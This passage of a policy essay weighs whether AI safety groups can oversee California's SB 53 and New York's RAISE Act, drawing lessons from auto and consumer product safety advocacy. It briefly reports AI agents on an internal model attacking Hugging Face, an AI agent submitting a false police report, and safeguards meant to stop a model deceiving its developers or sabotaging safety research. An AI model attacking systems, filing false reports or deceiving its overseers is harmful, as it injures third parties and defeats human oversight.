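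Those officials have good reasons to put present harms first. The parents of a child hurt by a chatbot can testify, while a risk assessment that understates the danger of a biological attack may have no victim. Work on present harms could help by training lawyers and investigators to understand AI companies, but it could also use up their time, much as recalls came to dominate NHTSA's work.

Aviation specialists nicknamed the Federal Aviation Administration the "tombstone agency" because it acted only after people had died, and Fodouop fears that NHTSA is earning the same name. Crashes involving automated driving had killed ten people in five years before NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report them. Waiting to act until the first disaster on the scale that SB 53 covers would be much worse. Incident reports are the obvious alternative to deaths as evidence of danger, but California will anonymize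 its summaries of them, so critics won't be able to use the summaries to single out a company, as they can with NHTSA's crash records.

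## Whether AI safety advocates are prepared for the work after enactment

After 1966, a few small consumer groups did most of the outside work of watching NHTSA. Groups concerned with catastrophic AI risk now have laws of their own to watch. Whether they are prepared depends on five abilities, which usually leave public traces when a group has them:

- It can give an agency technical evidence that is specific enough to change a rule or hold up later in court.
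- It can persuade legislators to fund the agency.
- It can help skilled people get jobs in the agency and stay there.
- It can check in public whether companies comply.
- It can sue, or help the officials who do.

An ability is "present" if groups have used it and companies or officials had to respond. It is "partial" if groups have done only part of the work, and "not shown" if there is no public evidence of it. Groups may still have an ability rated "not shown", because much of this work happens in private meetings and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

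### What a few people did about cars and household products

Ralph Nader and Consumers Union founded the Center for Auto Safety in 1970. Center for Auto Safety's *50 years of safety* lists a staff of three: a lawyer who runs it, an engineer formerly at the Missile Defense Agency, and a membership manager. The Center took in $222,000 in 2024 and spent $557,000, according to ProPublica's *Center For Auto Safety Inc*, which draws on tax filings. At that rate, its net assets of just under $1 million would last about three years. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, is larger but spent only $2.24 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Advocates For Highway And Auto Safety*.

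The field has also relied on the same people for decades. Clarence Ditlow ran the Center for Auto Safety for about 40 years, until he died in 2016. Joan Claybrook, the former head of NHTSA, was 83 when she led the writing of the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021). Eleven people from five organizations helped her. In the foreword, Nader calls them representative of "a very small corps of citizen safety champions" and complains that reporters ignore the subject because official inaction doesn't count as news.

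The Center collects complaints from car owners and uses them to campaign for recalls. It says it has testified more than 50 times before Congress and state legislatures and played a key role in ten major recalls. These claims are hard to check, and even the size of the recalls is uncertain. The Center counts 29 million General Motors vehicles with faulty ignition switches, while ConsumerAffairs' *Auto safety crusader Clarence Ditlow dies* gives the number as 11 million. But it is fairly clear that a tiny group could repeatedly get the attention of NHTSA and some of the world's largest companies.

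The Center's work on tires led to a recall but not, at first, to a stricter safety standard. In *On Delays in National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) Rulemaking*, Ditlow (2013) told a Senate subcommittee that the Center campaigned successfully in 1978 for the recall of 19.5 million Firestone 500 tires, which had caused 41 deaths. A congressional committee also recommended a stricter tire standard, because the existing one dated from a time when few cars had radial tires. NHTSA did not act on the recommendation. Congress ordered a new standard only after Firestone recalled another 14.4 million tires in 2000, which Ditlow linked to 240 deaths. The old standard was not the only cause of those deaths, since many of the tires recalled in 2000 were on SUVs that rolled over easily.

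Advocates had even less success when they asked for new standards. In 1972 Carl Nash of the Public Interest Research Group, another group in Nader's circle, petitioned NHTSA to require fuses in cars' electrical circuits, but NHTSA took no action. Ford later recalled 9 million vehicles for ignition switches that could short out and start fires, and then 16 million for a similar fault in a cruise control switch. Some of the fires began in parked cars and burned down houses. Ditlow implies that a rule on fuses would have prevented these fires. That is plausible, but it depends on what the rule would have required.

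The Center was also right about airbags well before NHTSA acted. In the 1970s, the Center proposed testing them for occupants of all sizes, but the industry opposed the idea and NHTSA dropped it. In 1998, Congress had to order protection for children and small women.

Public Citizen did better in court when it got NHTSA's weak tire-pressure rule overturned little more than a year after the agency issued it. The Center was a co-plaintiff, according to Public Citizen's *Automakers Cannot Install Ineffective Systems for Detecting Underinflated Tires, Appeals Court Rules* (2003). Public Citizen later challenged the rewritten rule, but that challenge failed for lack of standing.

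The Consumer Federation of America has a similarly mixed record with the CPSC. In one success, it campaigned with bereaved parents and other consumer groups for a binding standard for dressers, which can tip over onto children who climb them. The Federation reports that such furniture killed at least 199 children between January 2000 and April 2022. Congress ordered a standard in December 2022, and the CPSC adopted it the next year.

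The Federation has had less success in getting the CPSC more money. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* describes an appeal to Congress by consumer and environmental groups, testing laboratories, and even manufacturers and retailers. Yet the agency's budget bought less in 2025 than it had in 2021. NHTSA's advocates had the same problem. In 2010 Ditlow told the Senate that expecting NHTSA to regulate the car industry on less than $200 million a year was like asking a high school basketball team to beat the Los Angeles Lakers. Ten years later the vehicle safety budget was $194 million, and Claybrook and her colleagues asked for $1 billion.

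Advocates sometimes got jobs inside the agencies. Claybrook served at NHTSA, and Jason Levine, who ran the Center after Ditlow, later became the CPSC's executive director. But these were senior posts, and filling them did little to relieve the shortage of engineers.

This is a modest benchmark. The groups were persistent and knew their subject, but on their own they usually won recalls rather than standards.

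### Technical advice on AI rules

SB 53 leaves advocates few rules to comment on. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators' concessions to the bill's opponents included dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and a power for the attorney general to adjust parts of the law by regulation. Advocates who want a better definition of a frontier developer now have to persuade the Department of Technology to recommend one, then persuade the legislature to pass it.

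Europe provides better evidence that AI safety advocates are able to do this work. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and several of them had worked on catastrophic risk for years. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about losing control of AI, chaired one of the drafting groups, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, was a vice-chair. They weren't representing a campaign, but they had to turn a general duty to reduce risk into steps that a company can follow and an official can check, as a good technical comment does.

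It is less clear whether anyone has had similar influence on California's Department of Technology or New York's DIGIT. The groups will have more to work on in 2027, when the department makes its first recommendations and DIGIT starts receiving reports under the RAISE Act.

### A proposal to share safety reports

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) gives a good example of what implementation work on AI might look like. It starts with the danger of models that developers use only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that would normally block risky cyber activity.

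Officials have to rely on what developers report about such models. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, so the idea is more practical there than in California, where the reports go to an emergency services office.

The proposal could help states that have no reporting law. For example, an attorney general already investigating a developer might learn that New York had received a report of a similar incident. The proposal would also be quick to carry out, because no legislature would have to vote.

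But sharing reports won't improve them. If the RAISE Act's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, New York may have nothing to share. The state would also have to make sure its confidentiality rules allow the transfer and a recipient's public records law doesn't expose the reports. If one leaked, developers would probably tell DIGIT as little as possible afterward. Each state would also need someone who can understand the reports.

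These are ordinary administrative problems, and solving them takes people who know how state regulators exchange files. Knowing that is different from knowing how to persuade a legislator to vote for a bill. Narayan's article shows that at least one person is thinking about such problems, but it doesn't show that any state will adopt the idea.

### Money and staff for the regulators

Coglianese considers changes in NHTSA's budget a more plausible explanation for its rulemaking trends than its losses in court. If so, an advocate who won the agency more money may have done as much for safety as one who won a lawsuit. AI groups have not yet shown that they can win funding for an agency, and SB 53 came with no appropriation.

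The best-known federal attempt was mainly about legal status. In October 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and a technology industry association organized a letter in which more than 60 companies and nonprofits asked Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute in statute by the end of that year. Congress didn't, which left the Commerce Department free to rename the institute and change its mission in 2025. But the letter shows that safety groups and AI companies can jointly request more government capacity, as manufacturers and consumer groups did for the CPSC.

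New York may be an easier place to start because fees on large developers will pay for DIGIT's oversight, so advocates there don't have to win a new appropriation. They could instead give DIGIT evidence on what AI evaluators earn and how many it needs, before it settles into a budget too small to hire them.

AI groups have done more to put skilled people in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs a fellowship that places people with technical knowledge in federal agencies and congressional offices. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano, the founder of a nonprofit AI alignment research group, as its head of AI safety. Auto safety groups had no close equivalent to Horizon, although experts were less scarce in their field.

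But Horizon works mainly in Washington, while officials in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels enforce the binding duties on frontier developers. DIGIT's first full-time employee came from an AI security company. A fellowship also lasts only a year or two, and the number of fellows who stay matters most to an agency. A new administration can also change what an expert is there to do, as happened at the AI Safety Institute.

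### Checking what companies do

AI groups have done best at public monitoring. The Midas Project, for example, made a precise complaint that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. The model was the first that OpenAI had put in its high-risk category for cybersecurity, and the safeguards were meant to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

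According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that one of OpenAI's earlier, weaker models had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

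The Midas Project may have been wrong about the law, but it compared a specific promise with a specific product and got a public explanation within days. The attorney general sued OpenAI nine months later, but over other conduct and under other laws.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A watchdog can hold a company only to what its framework promises, so other groups judge developers by their own criteria. The Future of Life Institute, for example, grades them in its AI Safety Index, where no company scored higher than a C+ in 2025. Carmakers responded when the insurers' institute rated their cars, but the institute could crash the cars itself, while the Index relies heavily on what companies disclose.

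The new laws will not give watchdogs much more information. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that incident reports under New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 are exempt from the states' public records laws. Advocates therefore can't use them to build a database the way the Center for Auto Safety built one from drivers' complaints. Employees may be a better source, since SB 53 bars developers from silencing staff who reasonably believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking the law. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, California's attorney general must also publish an annual report starting in 2027, separate from the one on incidents.

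### Going to court

National Law Review notes that SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue a developer for breaking the law, so advocates can't bring such a case. The parents who sued over rear-view cameras could at least ask a court to enforce a deadline Congress had set.

That is probably why the four groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 used California's Unfair Competition Law. The groups, which include the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, have experienced lawyers. Their complaint lists as counsel Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Public Citizen has been suing federal agencies for decades. The complaint relies on the companies' own warnings about AI and on recent incidents, such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

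The groups still have to show the loss of money or property that this law requires. According to the Associated Press, they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. This argument is reasonable in California, where the state supreme court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing a policy of the insurer Aetna.

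The remedy will be much harder to win. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, a very large step for one state court to take under a general business law. Even if they succeeded, California would be no better able to check frameworks or read incident reports. A narrower case, such as a suit to make an agency publish an overdue report, would attract less attention but do more for implementation. California's first anonymized incident summary is due in January 2027, and if it is late, advocates may have a chance to bring such a suit.

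Auto safety advocates also had rich allies. State Farm, an insurance company, brought the case that saved the passive-restraint standard. Insurers had reason to care about auto safety because they paid for injuries in crashes. They may have less reason to care about catastrophic AI risk, because an insurer that refuses to cover a risk doesn't save money when somebody reduces it. According to the groups' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

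| Ability | Auto and product safety groups | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Technical advice on rules | Present, though agencies often ignored it | Partial: experts helped draft the EU code, but influence in California and New York is unclear |
| Winning appropriations | Partial: large increases mostly followed crises, such as the 2007 toy recalls | Not shown |
| Skilled people in agencies | Partial: mainly senior appointments | Partial: fellowships and one prominent appointment, mostly in Washington |
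| Public monitoring | Present | Present, but limited to what companies publish |
| Court action | Present | Partial: an able legal team, but no ruling yet and no right to sue under SB 53 |

### Who pays for this work

There appear to be no public figures on how AI safety funders divide their money between passing laws and implementing them. Grant databases usually list the recipient and the cause, and one grant to a policy group may pay for both kinds of work. So it isn't possible to say that funders neglect implementation, although the grades above are consistent with that.

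In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, a group that supports political candidates who favor AI regulation. That would fund the Center for Auto Safety for about 36 years at its 2024 rate of spending. The comparison is a little unfair, because elections are expensive and AI specialists earn more than consumer advocates. But it suggests that donors could pay a few people to watch DIGIT and the Office of Emergency Services full-time for a small part of what they already spend on AI politics.

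US tax law also makes much of this work easy to fund. It limits how much charities can spend on lobbying, but it defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, so commenting on a regulation, suing an agency or publishing a compliance tracker generally doesn't count. Asking a legislature for an appropriation does count, which may be one reason charities do less of it.

### The case for putting people elsewhere

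An organization with ten good people might reasonably assign all of them to legislation. There is still no comprehensive federal law on AI safety, and a bad one could override existing state laws. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI, so legislation in the next two years could matter more than how DIGIT handles its paperwork. Ditlow's testimony supports focusing on legislation. He said that after NHTSA's early years, major new standards came from Congress, with rare exceptions. Advocates therefore often got the most from NHTSA by going back to Congress for another statute.

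This is a good reason to put most of the ten on legislation, but not all of them. California legislators gave up the audits and the attorney general's regulatory power while SB 53 was still a bill. Someone who had tried to enforce a safety law would have known how important those clauses were and might have given up something else instead. That knowledge will also be useful when Congress decides what powers and how much money to give a federal regulator.

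If a catastrophe could happen within a year or two, as some advocates believe, a regulator that needs five years to become competent won't prevent it. But a new federal law would take time too. California's SB 53 is already in force, so pressing the state to use it may be one of the faster options.

Technical research competes more strongly for scarce people. The four groups suing the AI companies say that no reliable method exists for controlling advanced AI systems. If they are right, no regulator can require companies to use one, and finding one would do more than commenting on rules. Some research would help both causes, though. NHTSA lost its 1972 case because it lacked a crash-test dummy that gave repeatable results, and AI regulators will need repeatable tests too. Many of the other jobs don't compete with research, since a lawyer who is good at budget hearings probably wouldn't have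 worked on AI alignment anyway.

Other advocates would rather work directly with companies, which can change their practices in weeks. METR already has access at Anthropic that SB 53 doesn't give any state official. The record on window blinds suggests some caution, because the industry's voluntary standard improved most when the CPSC was considering its own rule. A developer can also revise its safety framework after negotiating it with advocates. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but somebody outside the company still has to read the new version and notice what is missing.
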